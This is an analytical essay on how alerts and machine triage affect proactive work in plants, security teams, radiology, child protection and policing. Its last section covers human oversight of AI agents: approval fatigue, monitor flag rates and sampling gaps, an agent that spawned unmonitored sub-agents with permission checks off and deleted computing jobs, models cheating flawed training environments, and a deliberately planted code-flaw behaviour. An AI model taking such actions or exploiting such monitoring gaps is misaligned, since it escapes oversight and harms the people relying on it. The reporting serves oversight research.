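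The queue formed because alarms arrived faster than operators could handle them. Fifteen alarms at 19 seconds each take nearly five minutes out of ten, but 30 at 26 seconds each would take 13. At the recommended rate of one alarm every ten minutes, an operator who took 19 seconds per alarm would spend only 3% of the time on alarms. Real alarms often need more diagnosis than simulated ones, so the true share is surely higher, but it could be far below the 100% that a literal reading of the ten-minute rule implies. At 19 seconds per alarm, Milford Haven's 275 alarms would have taken two operators about 44 minutes each, four times as long as they had.

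Participants in the experiments had nothing to do except answer alarms, so the results cannot show whether alarms crowd out scanning. Chemical Processing's article, co-written by the professor who supervised the research, acknowledges that monitoring, paperwork and phone calls add to the workload in a real control room, and it treats the results as an upper limit. The professionals sacrificed low-priority alarms first, but in a real control room they might well sacrifice scanning before that. If so, scanning would start to suffer at rates well below the ten to 20 alarms at which the students slowed down.

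Other experiments varied the number of alarms operators received while running a plant. In the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The Effects of Alarm Display, Processing, and Availability on Crew Performance* (2000), six two-person crews of professional operators each ran 16 trials on a full nuclear plant simulator. Removing nuisance alarms cut the number of alarms by about 50%, and removing redundant alarms as well brought the total reduction to about 75%.

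The crews detected and handled every disturbance, with or without the alarm cuts. Having fewer alarms made little difference to the plant's performance, the crews' workload or their understanding of the plant's state. The researchers think the operators compensated by changing how they gathered information. If alarms had been keeping these crews from watching the process, removing three-quarters of the alarms should have improved their understanding more than it did.

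The operators still strongly preferred having as few alarms as possible. They also preferred hiding the less important alarms, with the option to look them up, to moving them to a separate low-priority screen, which they thought might distract them. Over the 16 scenarios, they did not identify any important information that the alarm processing had removed.

*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025), a simulator study, comes closer to measuring scanning. The researchers recruited 92 people, mostly chemical engineering master's students, to run a simulated formaldehyde plant through three faults, and analysed data from 87 of them. One group had the original alarms, and another had alarms with the non-critical ones filtered out. A third group also had on-screen procedures, and a fourth had those plus an AI system that detected the fault early and suggested steps.

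The experiment measured how many of the plant's process displays each participant opened. Participants with more time to look around should open more, but the number did not differ significantly between the groups with and without filtered alarms in any of the three faults. Adding on-screen procedures or AI advice made no significant difference either. The count is an imperfect measure, since a participant who opens many displays could be checking the plant thoroughly or be lost.

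Filtering did help in the most difficult fault, which set off an alarm flood. Participants with filtered alarms let the reactor reach its highest temperature alarm significantly less often, although they adjusted the cooling less accurately. AI advice led to much faster recovery in the two easier faults, but during the flood its only significant effect was that participants acknowledged more alarms.

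Some experiments suggest that the rate at which alarms arrive matters more than the share of them that are useful. In *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, Stanton et al. asked people to pick out target alarms that made up 2%, 6% or 10% of the total, with one alarm arriving every 1, 4 or 8 seconds. The rate affected how many targets people detected, but the share of targets did not. Even the slowest rate amounts to 75 alarms in ten minutes, so the result applies to alarm floods. It does not contradict the earlier arithmetic about precision, which concerned staff time.

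More realistic trials tend to measure workload and output. *Impact of alarm management and automation on abnormal operations* (2022) tested 11 qualified operators on a high-fidelity simulator with three levels of alarm management, and recorded the workload they reported and the material they lost through flaring. Neither measure would show whether operators spent more time looking for trouble before an alarm sounded.

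### Alarm rationalisation

Plants reduce alarms mainly by rationalisation, in which a team of operators and engineers reviews every alarm and deletes those that need no action. For example, a light that only shows that a pump has started would no longer be an alarm. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* gives the underlying principle that every alarm should have a defined response and leave the operator enough time to carry it out. For each alarm, the team records what would happen if nobody responded, what the operator should do, and what limit and priority the alarm should have.

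A full review takes a lot of staff time, so the IChemE Safety Centre suggests that plants with reasonably good systems begin with "bad actors", the alarms that repeat often and needlessly. Fixing these alone can cut most of the alarm load. HPOG's guidance describes a petrochemical plant where nine alarms produced 85% of the alarm activity before a review. Engineers can estimate the effect of a proposed change by applying it to the past month's alarms and counting how many would still have sounded.

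Changing the sound of an alarm can also help. exida describes a control room where three operators share one horn. Each has to stop and check every alarm, so each alarm interrupts two people who don't need to act on it. If the three share the alarms equally, giving each operator a distinct tone would mean each had to check only about a third of them.

Supporters of alarm rationalisation expect operators to use the time they gain for proactive work. One of exida's customers rated a control room as normal if operators spent 40% of their time on alarms, good at 10% and excellent at 4%. Operators typically spent 75% of their time on reactive, unscheduled work of all kinds, and the company wanted scheduled, proactive work to take up 50 to 80%. Cutting the time spent on alarms from 40% to 4% would free more than four hours of a 12-hour shift. If operators spent all of those hours on proactive work,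 the proactive share of their time would rise from 25% to 61%, within the company's target.

These were goals, and exida does not report whether the customer achieved them. Even if it did, operators would still spend 39% of their time on reactive work, nearly all of it unrelated to alarms. Phone calls and requests from field staff could easily take up the hours that rationalisation frees. Scheduled work also includes tasks that do nothing to prevent accidents, such as writing shift reports.

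The usual measurements of alarm systems cannot show whether alarms crowd out proactive work. ISA's *Alarm Monitoring, Assessment, and Audit* (2022), the technical report on checking whether an alarm system works well, does not cover analysis of operators' actions. The IChemE Safety Centre suggests that the average alarm rate can indicate whether operators are able to be proactive, but this only infers their ability from the number of alarms. A plant could meet every alarm target without knowing whether its operators spend the time between alarms scanning the process or chatting. Eye tracking before and after an alarm rationalisation would give a much better answer, though operators may find it intrusive.

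Operators may also scan poorly for reasons other than alarms. Amazu and colleagues note that operators can lose track of the process during long periods of monitoring highly automated equipment. In the comparison of displays in PTQ, operators using advanced screens spotted far more trouble before any alarm, which suggests that what they can see matters as well. The Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* likewise advises companies to look beyond the number of alarms.

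### Breakdowns and planned maintenance at DuPont

The displacement is easier to see in maintenance. A mechanic repairing a failed pump cannot be inspecting a working one, and the failed pump may have stopped production. In the early 1990s, John Sterman, who helped develop the capability-trap model, studied this problem with colleagues at the chemical company DuPont. The company had found that it spent 10 to 30% more on maintenance, relative to the value of its plants, than the industry's leaders, yet its equipment ran 10 to 15% less of the time.

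The researchers traced the problem to years of cost-cutting. When budgets fell, mechanics still had to fix whatever had broken, so they postponed inspections and planned repairs. Worn parts stayed in service, and some failed and damaged the equipment around them. Hurried repairs introduced new faults. With more machines out of action, production managers became reluctant to stop a working machine for an inspection, which delayed planned work further. By then the plants were spending heavily on maintenance, but most of the work was repairing breakdowns.

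Ordering more planned maintenance was not enough to reverse this. Inspectors must stop working machines while existing faults continue to cause breakdowns, so costs and downtime rise before they fall. In the team's simulation, planned maintenance brought lasting gains only when plants also reduced new faults, for example by using better parts and operating machines more carefully. The team turned the simulation into a board game so that mechanics, operators and managers could experience the temporary decline without giving up. After playing, small groups went back to their plants to remove the causes of particular failures.

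Maintenance costs then fell by about a fifth on average at plants that took part, but rose at comparable plants that did not. A refinery in Lima, Ohio, then owned by BP, adopted the same approach, and its average time between pump failures rose from about 12 months to 58. The plants that joined may have had more committed managers, so the game probably did not cause the whole difference. Neither result measures the hours mechanics spent on planned work.

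The DuPont case is strong evidence that urgent repairs can crowd out prevention, and that neglecting prevention can lead to more repairs. It is weaker evidence about automated alerts, because the urgent work came from equipment that had actually failed, whereas many sensor warnings turn out to be false.

### Predictive maintenance

Predictive maintenance uses sensors and software to forecast failures, for example from a pump's vibration. The resulting work is reactive in that an alert starts it, but it is meant to prevent a breakdown. Whether such warnings leave more time for planned work depends mainly on how often they are right and how many failures they catch.

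Suppose a crew spends 120 hours a month on five breakdowns, at 24 hours each. Sensors now warn of all five early enough for planned repairs of eight hours each, but the crew spends three hours checking each warning, true or false.

| Warnings a month | Failures caught | Checking (hours) | Repairs (hours) | Change in total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 of 5 | 60 | 40 | −20 |
| 50 | 5 of 5 | 150 | 40 | +70 |
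| 20 | 3 of 5 | 60 | 72 | +12 |

If the sensors catch every failure, the crew saves time as long as it receives no more than 26 warnings a month, so at least 19% of them must be real. With 50 warnings, the software would prevent all five breakdowns, as promised, but still take 70 hours from other jobs. The company might accept this, because an unplanned shutdown can cost far more than the mechanics' time.

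The effect on the schedule also depends on how early the warning arrives. If a crew has three weeks' notice of a failure, it can add the repair to the next planned stop and hardly change the schedule. A repair made with three hours' notice is as disruptive as a breakdown, though probably shorter and safer. A cautious manager may also delay a scheduled job by sending a mechanic straight away to check a warning that could have waited, even in a month when the sensors save time overall.

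Dadashi and Sharples, who studied systems that monitor the condition of infrastructure, report that false alarms and alarm floods can make it very difficult to diagnose faults and act on them. This is evidence that warnings can hinder repairs, but it doesn't measure how much planned work crews postponed to deal with the warnings.

There is little field evidence on whether automated warnings crowd out preventive work in industrial plants. Research on predictive maintenance has concentrated on how accurately models forecast failures, and company case studies usually emphasize avoided downtime. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have compared how many hours crews spent on breakdown repairs, warning checks and planned work before and after plants installed sensors. It is therefore unclear whether the warnings have mostly replaced breakdown work, added to crews' workload or delayed scheduled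 jobs.

Many plants could test whether alarms crowd out preventive work, because they already log each maintenance job as a work order with a type, a due date and the hours spent. A company that installs sensors at some sites before others could compare the share of planned jobs that crews finish on time at sites with and without sensors. It would need a separate code for checks prompted by warnings, because if crews logged false warnings as inspections, planned maintenance would appear to grow.

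## What has been measured where machines rank or filter alerts

Plants reduce alarms by deleting the ones that need no action, while security teams and hospitals increasingly use software to judge each alert or scan as it arrives. Some researchers have compared people with and without such software. Most of these trials measured speed and accuracy. None of those described here counted hours of proactive work, so they are a better test of whether the software saves time than of how people use the time saved.

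### A randomised trial of phishing triage

Large companies ask employees to report suspicious emails, and most of the reported emails are harmless. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested an AI agent that sorts these reports. Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent, but the 167 professional analysts in the trial came from outside the company.

Each analyst judged 25 emails. One group saw them in random order. A second group had a ranked queue, with the emails the agent flagged as malicious at the front, but did not know that a machine had ordered it. The third group had the same queue and also saw the agent's verdicts and reasons. Bono planted two errors in each queue, so the agent caught four of the five malicious emails and wrongly flagged one harmless email.

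Analysts had to judge every email, so ranking saved little time. Those who saw the agent's verdicts took about 50 minutes for the whole queue, compared with 57 minutes for those without the agent, a difference that could be due to chance. (The paper labels these times as seconds per email, but the figures are consistent only as minutes per queue.) However, analysts who saw the verdicts spent 53% longer on each malicious email.

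The trial's main result, which is partly calculated, is that analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. Bono used the analysts' measured work on the flagged emails and assumed that the agent closed all the others without an analyst reading them, as Microsoft's product does. This assumption turns the ranked queue into a filter, which accounted for 83% of the gain. The agent's verdicts and explanations accounted for the rest. With the planted errors and a higher share of malicious emails, the gain fell to 3.1 times.

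At the speeds recorded in the trial, 100 reported emails, 12 of them malicious, would take about 3.9 hours to review without the agent. Reading only the 12 flagged emails would take 34 minutes. The trial did not track the rest of the analysts' working day, so it cannot show how a real team would spend the three hours saved. Bono suggests that organisations that had thought phishing reports yielded too few real attacks to justify much staff time may now find them worthwhile, which is the kind of rebound sceptics expect.

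The filter may also miss more attacks. Analysts without the agent found 79% of the malicious emails, while analysts and an agent that made the planted errors would together have found 70%. When Bono adjusted for the analysts' experience, the gap shrank to 4 percentage points and was not statistically significant. But each group had only about 50 people, too few to rule out a real drop in detection.

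Having analysts also read the unflagged emails might not catch many of the malicious ones the agent missed. When the agent wrongly called a malicious email harmless, analysts who saw its verdict missed the email 46% of the time, compared with 17% for analysts without the agent. Bono treats this as a reason to close unflagged emails unread, but it is an equally good reason to have someone check a random sample of them without seeing the agent's verdict.

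### Other security tests and vendors' claims

Other recent tests measured how well software judged alerts but did not time any analysts. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) tested a filter on 1,247 alerts, about 18% of which were attacks. The filter left 18.4% of the alerts for people to investigate and missed 3.1% of the attacks, or about seven. The best existing method in the study missed 40.4% of the attacks, though it left people with less to investigate.

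The filter dismissed roughly 1,000 alerts, which would have taken people about 340 hours at 20 minutes each. The saving would be less impressive where attacks are rarer. The filter passed about 1.2% of the harmless alerts, so if only 0.01% of alerts were real, as in the large operation that Ndichu and colleagues cite, people would receive nearly 120 false alerts for every real one.

*SIR-Bench* (2026) describes an agent that recognised 97.1% of 475 real incidents and rejected 73.4% of 319 false alerts. The paper compares this with analysts under time pressure, who typically recognise 85 to 90% of real incidents and reject 70 to 80% of false alerts. The analysts' ranges come from operational data on other cases. If this agent had filtered the ten-person team's 109 daily alerts, about 35 would have remained, and the daily work would have fallen from 36 hours to 12.

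Banstola and colleagues tested their assistant on live tickets without a comparison group. Their university centre had 10 to 20 student analysts at a time, two full-time analysts and two managers. The analysts mainly did the initial sorting of alerts, so a student who closed one ticket early would most likely have opened the next. An assistant can therefore make such a team faster without giving anyone time to hunt for threats.

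In a SANS survey (2026), 79% of centres used AI tools but only 36% had built them into a defined workflow. If both figures are shares of all centres, fewer than half of the centres that use AI have such a workflow. The others may not have settled which alerts the software can close, or what analysts should do with any time it saves.

Vendors' claims are much more confident. SANS's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026), which the vendor TandemTrace sponsored, calculates that investigating 4,500 alerts a day for ten minutes each would take nearly 94 full-time analysts. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that somebody must investigate every alert. A filter would free less time than that for teams that already leave alerts unread.

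The paper also reports that organisations using AI security tools identify and contain breaches about 108 days sooner. Those organisations may have bigger budgets or more skilled staff, and a faster response does not show that analysts spent fewer hours on alerts. The paper's claim that analysts spend 80 to 90% of their time chasing false positives and ExtraHop's estimate of 44% for proactive work cannot both be true of the same centre.

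### Urgent scans at the front of the list

Radiologists interpret scans that other doctors have requested, so nearly all the work on their lists is reactive. Studies of ranked lists can show whether reporting some scans faster delays others, but they provide no direct evidence about proactive work. Their advantage over police studies is that hospital systems automatically record when a scan arrives and when a radiologist reports it.

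Wismüller and Stockmaster (2020), in *A Prospective Randomized Clinical Trial for Measuring Radiology Study Reporting Time*, tested software that checks head CT scans for bleeding in the skull. Over 14 days at one hospital, 122 of 620 scans tested positive. The software flagged about half of these, chosen at random, on the radiologists' list and left the rest unmarked. Radiologists reported on flagged scans after an average of 73 minutes and on unmarked ones after 132.

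Radiologists still read every scan, so the software changed the order of the list without removing any scans from it. Wismüller and Stockmaster did not report how long the other 498 patients waited. About five of those patients had bleeding that the software had missed.

Studies of machine ranking often do not measure the harm of delaying cases that the software does not flag. A systematic review, *Artificial intelligence for abnormality detection in high volume neuroimaging* (2024), found two studies in which AI sorted brain scans before radiologists saw them. In one, the median time to report non-urgent scans that the software flagged fell from 512 minutes to 19. Neither study examined whether delaying the scans that the software did not flag caused harm.

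The benefit also depends on how long patients were already waiting. *Implementation of Machine Learning Software on the Radiology Worklist* compared how long head scans waited before a radiologist opened them. For outpatients, the median wait was 35 minutes for flagged scans and 326 minutes for the rest. In the emergency department, where radiologists opened most scans quickly anyway, the medians were 14 and 16 minutes. These comparisons cannot show how much of the outpatient gap arose because flagged scans were opened sooner and how much because the others were opened later.

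### When the other scans lose

The two-class queue that describes alerts and proactive tasks can also estimate the delay to unflagged scans. Let W be the average wait when a radiologist reads scans in order of arrival, ρ the total load, and ρ₊ the part of the load that comes from flagged scans. If all scans take equally long on average, and the radiologist finishes one scan before starting another, the waits are:

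Flagged scans: W(1 − ρ) / (1 − ρ₊)

Other scans: W / (1 − ρ₊)

In this model, ranking moves waiting time from flagged scans to the others and cannot reduce the average wait across all scans. The table assumes one radiologist and an average reading time of 30 minutes, as does *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025), from the US Food and Drug Administration. That paper treats a load of 80% as a moderately busy clinic.

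| Load | Share of scans flagged | Wait without ranking | Wait if flagged | Wait if not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 30 minutes | 16 minutes | 32 minutes |
| 80% | 10% | 120 minutes | 26 minutes | 130 minutes |
| 80% | 40% | 120 minutes | 35 minutes | 176 minutes |
| 95% | 10% | 570 minutes | 31 minutes | 630 minutes |

Unflagged scans wait slightly longer when the software flags few scans and much longer when it flags many. At a load of 95%, each flagged patient waits about nine hours less and each of the others waits one hour more. This fits what Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2024) found in *Applying queueing theory to evaluate wait-time-savings of triage algorithms*, that such software saves the most time in busy, short-staffed reading rooms. They suggest using the same method for software that ranks cybersecurity threats.

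Mastrianni and colleagues also simulated hospitals treating several urgent conditions. In one simulation, software gave priority to patients with two causes of stroke-like symptoms, but no software checked for a third, bleeding around the brain. Patients with that bleeding waited significantly longer than they would have without any AI. A low rank may mean only that nobody has built a detector for the case, which resembles the problem of intruders who trigger no alert.

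In *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence*, Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues (2020) estimated how ranking would change waiting times at a university hospital in Hamburg, where chest X-rays waited an average of 80 minutes for a report. In their simulation, ranking cut the average to 36 minutes for patients with a collapsed lung and raised it to 114 minutes for patients with normal X-rays. Mastrianni and colleagues apparently overlooked this estimate, since they believed nobody before them had quantified the delay to patients whom such software moves down the list.

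The software missed 18% of the collapsed lungs and could send those X-rays to the back of the list, so the longest wait for a patient with a collapsed lung rose from 890 minutes to 1,178. A more sensitive setting missed only 5%, but it flagged so many other X-rays that the longest wait was even longer, at 1,293 minutes.

A better remedy was to move any X-ray to the front once it had waited a fixed maximum time. This cut the longest wait to 979 minutes and added only three minutes to the average wait for collapsed lungs. A security team could do the same with low-ranked alerts, but it would have to give up its stopping rule.

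### Faster reading and unread scans

Ranking scans by urgency need not delay reports for patients with normal scans if the software also makes reading faster. Sridharan, Png and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*, tested software that ranked chest X-rays and drafted the reports at a Singapore hospital. Eight radiologists read 1,054 X-rays in order of arrival. After a four-week break, they read the same X-rays again with the software. The median time to produce a report fell from two minutes to 32 seconds. For normal X-rays, it fell to 12 seconds. Reports came sooner in every category of urgency.

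The radiologists had seen the X-rays before and had to use the drafting tool, so it may save less time in ordinary practice. The hospital reports about 145,000 chest X-rays a year. Even if the tool saved only one minute on each, radiologists would gain about 2,400 hours a year, more than one full-time post. Sridharan and colleagues did not study how radiologists would use that time. They warn that departments with fewer radiologists may leave apparently normal X-rays until later, which would make those patients wait longer.

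In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, software tagged 56.7% of breast scans as normal, but radiologists still read them. They spent an average of 39 seconds on each tagged scan and 67 seconds on each of the others. Filtering out the tagged scans unread would therefore have saved about 43% of the reading time. That is less than their share of the scans because radiologists already read them faster.

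In a simulation where nobody read the tagged scans, the programme still found 16.7% more cancers per person screened than the comparison group without AI. This suggests such a filter might be safe, though radiologists may read the remaining scans differently once they know the software has removed the easy ones.

### Faster reports without faster diagnosis

Reaching a flagged case sooner does not help much if the next step has its own queue. Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, analysed 93,326 chest X-rays requested by primary care staff at five English hospital trusts. On randomly chosen days, software prompted radiologists to report an X-ray immediately if it classified the image as abnormal. On the other days, radiologists could see the software's findings but got no prompt.

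The median time to a report was 34 hours on days with ranking and 47 on other days. Patients waited a median of 53 days for a CT scan with or without ranking. Lung cancer diagnosis took 44 days with ranking and 46 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Woznitza and colleagues suggest that hospitals lacked the capacity to report at once and arrange the next tests. In an earlier, smaller study by members of the same team, immediate reading followed by a same-day CT scan cut the time to diagnosis from 63 days to 32.

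The 13-hour improvement may also be exaggerated. Reports took about two days, so each day's list included X-rays from earlier days. A flagged X-ray from a ranking day could jump ahead of one from the day before, when there was no ranking. The earlier patient's longer wait would then count as part of the benefit of ranking. Woznitza and colleagues did not report separate times for flagged and unflagged X-rays, which would have helped to show how much ranking delayed the unflagged ones.

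Stroke care is different because a team is often ready to act on the result. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow*, a 2026 review, cites a study of software that detects blocked brain arteries. With the software, the procedure to clear the blockage began 23 minutes sooner after patients arrived at hospital than under standard care.

### Risk scores in child protection

Software can also advise people without reordering their work or closing cases. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, tested such software in a field experiment in a Colorado county with 4,681 children reported as possible victims of abuse or neglect. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which families to investigate, and chose about 30%.

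For a randomly chosen group of families, the team could look up a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether a child would enter foster care within two years. The score was based mainly on the family's past contact with child protection, not on the new allegation. Social workers did not have to use the score, but they mentioned it in their notes in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

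Teams with the score did not investigate significantly more families or hold significantly longer discussions, and they did not simply investigate the children with the highest scores. The content of their discussions changed somewhat. Their notes mentioned siblings or custody 4.1 percentage points more often and used words about time, such as "new" or "prior", 4.3 points more often. Grimon and Mills think the score spared people some of the effort of piecing together a family's history, so they could concentrate on how the new allegation fitted into it.

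The children seem to have benefited. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower in the group with scores, though this result narrowly missed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.068). A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations, a result that met the threshold (p = 0.046). The reductions were mostly in complicated cases, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty.

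Teams also appear to have made better choices about which families to investigate. Investigators found injuries on 6% of the children they visited when teams didn't have the score, and on about 11% when they did. Among children whom teams decided not to investigate, those whose team had seen a score later came to less harm.

Better decisions on scored cases could have come at the expense of unscored ones if social workers had given the unscored cases less attention. Grimon and Mills checked whether children without scores fared worse on days when more of the other children had them. They found no significant effect on investigations, discussion time or later harm, but their estimates were too imprecise to rule out an effect. The scores did not measurably free any time, so the experiment is evidence that machine advice can help people use the same hours better, but not that it frees hours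 for proactive work.

### Lower priority for police alerts

Some police departments, including Columbus, have lowered the priority of gunshot alerts, but it is hard to tell what effect this had without a comparison group. Chicago's delays don't show the effect either, because alerts there always had top priority. The queueing model gives a rough prediction. In the earlier example, where alerts raised the load on available officers from 90% to 92%, callers who shared one list with the alerts waited 28% longer.

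If alerts ranked below all calls, callers would wait only about 2% longer than without alerts, because the only added delay would come from officers already at an alert. The alerts would wait ten times as long as in the shared list. These figures are for a single worker, so waits in a real district would be shorter, but the pattern would be similar. VerBruggen likewise argues that ranking alerts correctly against other urgent calls is especially important when a department is short of staff.

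But the department would gain no time for proactive work without a rule for dropping alerts. For example, it could cancel an alert for a single bang if nobody has called 911 and no officer has been free within an hour, much like verified response for burglar alarms.

### Whether displacement vanishes, shrinks or moves

The table compares the five trials and field studies that timed people's work or recorded their decisions.

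| Study | What the machine did | Could people leave cases unread? | Where the time went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bono | Ranked emails | No, but Bono calculated the effect | More time on malicious emails, no significant saving overall |
| Wismüller and Stockmaster | Ranked scans | No | Earlier reports for flagged scans |
| Woznitza and colleagues | Ranked X-rays | No | Earlier reports, but no earlier diagnosis |
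| Sridharan and colleagues | Ranked X-rays and drafted reports | No | Less time per report, with no record of its later use |
| Grimon and Mills | Advised on each family | Teams could decline to investigate | Similar hours, apparently on children in greater need |

When people must finish the whole list, ranking means that the low-ranked cases are the ones displaced. This does little harm if those cases are harmless, but it can be dangerous if they include urgent ones the machine cannot recognise. Threat hunting would come below even the lowest-ranked alert, so ranking alone should not lead to more of it.

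Filters probably reduce how much alerts crowd out proactive work, because they reduce the hours that alerts require. The best estimates of the time saved, from phishing emails and breast scans, are calculations based on people who still read everything. They do not show whether a team that stopped reading the dismissed cases would do more proactive work, take on more alerts or lose staff.

Microsoft's customers could test whether filtering alerts leaves more time for proactive work, because the company's phishing agent already closes emails it classifies as harmless. A company with several similar security teams could give the agent to half of them, chosen at random, and record how many hours each team spends on triage and hunting.

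## Human review of alerts about AI systems

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task in many steps, for example by writing code, running it and fixing what fails. The people who oversee agents answer two main kinds of alerts. The first is a request for approval, which an agent sends as it works, and the person who set the task decides whether the next step may go ahead. The second comes from automated monitors, usually other language models, which read records of what agents have done and flag anything suspicious. Staff at the company running the agents review these flags.

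Proactive oversight is work that no alert prompts. Researchers read samples of activity that no monitor flagged, attack their own safeguards to find weak points (red-teaming), and investigate new kinds of failure. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published figures on approvals and flags, but no AI company seems to have published the hours its staff spend on proactive oversight.

### Requests for approval

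Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for approval by default before running a command or changing a file. Each request works like a dispatched alert because the agent waits for an answer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result approval fatigue, a form of alert fatigue.

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's requests to run commands, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). These requests can interrupt a developer dozens or hundreds of times a day. The approval rate alone is weak evidence of careless review, since most commands are harmless and a careful reader would approve nearly all of them too. Users also reject 39% of the plans that the agent submits for approval, so they do examine some requests closely.

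In an experiment, 1,053 paid professional testers worked on coding tasks, and one request in each session contained a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time overall, about 17% early in a session and 5% after 50 or more requests. This difference is close to what Ray and colleagues recommend measuring as alert fatigue. However, testers who reached 50 requests may have been clicking fastest from the start, which would exaggerate the difference. The testers also had no code of their own at risk, so developers guarding real projects may do better.

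If a developer receives 100 approval requests a day, spending a minute reading each one would take an hour and 40 minutes, while approving each in five seconds would take about eight minutes. The requests probably displace little other work because people answer them so quickly, but the quick answers let dangerous commands through. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point avoided requests by switching off the checks or clicking "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

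In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for most subscribers. A filter checks each action and blocks those it classifies as risky, and the agent goes back to asking the user for approval if the filter blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. The filter blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety software had flagged, serious harm that the user had not asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users choose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

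Users seem to have used at least some of the saved time to run more agents. Business customers who used auto mode completed about 25% more pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for review) than those who didn't, though they may have been more active to begin with. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer named Kai describes opening three or four sessions at once and checking in when necessary. Kai still reviews by hand any work that affects other teams. This extra work resembles the rebound that sceptics of filtering expect, and it gives colleagues more code to review. Neither the customer data nor Kai's account shows whether users spent more time looking for problems that the filter had missed.

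### Flags from monitors

Anthropic's staff use agents for research and engineering, and monitors read some of that activity afterwards. Anthropic's April 2026 report on the risks of its model Claude Mythos Preview describes two monitors. One reads only the model's output, including its written reasoning, and flagged 1.2% of what it read. The other also reads the instructions the model received, and flagged about 1%. More software then removes 95% of the second monitor's flags and summarises the rest, sending a researcher about 30 summaries a week. Across both monitors, researchers read about 50 full records of agents' work a week.

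The table applies the second monitor's rates to invented volumes, assuming that the researchers' time stays fixed.

| Stage | One million exchanges a week | Ten million exchanges a week |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the monitor | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Left after the second stage | 500 | 5,000 |
| Summaries that reach a researcher | 30 | 30 |

The assumption is plausible because the company gave the same figure, about 50 records a week, in April and August. The company may have reused the text, but if the number did hold steady, how much people read probably depends more on reviewers' time than on agents' activity.

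At half an hour per record, reviewing 50 records a week takes 25 hours, less than one full-time post. Unless some records lead to long investigations, these reviews cannot take much time from proactive oversight. However, the reviewers are researchers in AI control, the study of how to prevent harm from AI systems that people cannot fully trust, and they are probably among the people best placed to do proactive work.

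Keeping the load this small means that some real problems never reach a person. Anthropic tested the second stage by adding five records from a red-teaming exercise to a day's traffic, and it forwarded four of them. The monitor had flagged two real incidents in which the model accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs, but the second stage did not forward them because it focused on more serious risks.

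### Reading what no monitor has flagged

Automated monitors read some of the unflagged activity, and people read much less of it. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), from the security blog ai.rud.is, gives the monitoring rates from Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). The monitor that sees both instructions and output reads 25% of the consequential actions by the most common coding agents and 0.2% of other traffic with signs of tool use.

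If a task involves 20 such actions and the monitor samples each one independently, it has a 99.7% chance of reading at least one at a 25% sampling rate, but only about a 4% chance at 0.2%. Another monitor that reads only output covers part of this gap. ai.rud.is also describes an employee's agent that no monitor covered. It started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted many computing jobs. Staff discovered the agents only because of the deletions.

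No one has published the share of unflagged activity that people read. In its April report, Anthropic said that researchers spent tens of hours reading records from training and testing, and that they chose a substantial minority of these at random or by other methods that did not depend on a model's scores. They found few important cases that the monitors had missed. If they spent 40 hours in total, a third of it on random records at ten minutes each, they would have read about 80 random records. Even if all 80 were harmless, up to nearly 4% of all records could still contain a problem, at 95% confidence.

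Outside evaluators do some of the proactive work. A staff member from METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, spent three weeks red-teaming Anthropic's monitors and found several new weaknesses, some of which the company has since fixed. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the risks from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Outside evaluators have a form of protected time because they don't have to answer the company's daily flags.

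Auditors can also have too much to read. In October 2026 Anthropic agreed to give METR researchers the same access as employees. Jacob Krell, a security consultant quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, predicted that a six-person team would "spend most of its capacity just keeping up" with internal documents while also designing its own evaluations. His prediction fits the view that reactive work crowds out proactive work, but he made it before the researchers had produced any results.

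Proactive checks can miss problems that monitors detect. Anthropic trained a model to put flaws into code under certain conditions, then had an audit team look for the problem. The audit missed it, but the monitors detected the behaviour. Audits had found the misbehaving models in earlier exercises of this kind.

### When flags outran the reviewers

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) provides the closest thing to direct evidence of overload. Models train partly on automatically scored practice tasks, called environments, and can learn to cheat if the scoring is flawed. Monitors flag suspect environments, and a person decides whether each flag is right. By spring 2026, the company was producing environments faster than it could check them, and faults were appearing faster than it could filter or fix them.

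In April the company stopped all changes to these environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of those in use and brought them back only after fixing them. Reviewers had also wrongly dismissed some flags as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. The cause could be fatigue, poor criteria or flags that were hard to judge. The company is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag, which may slow each review unless the monitors also become more precise.

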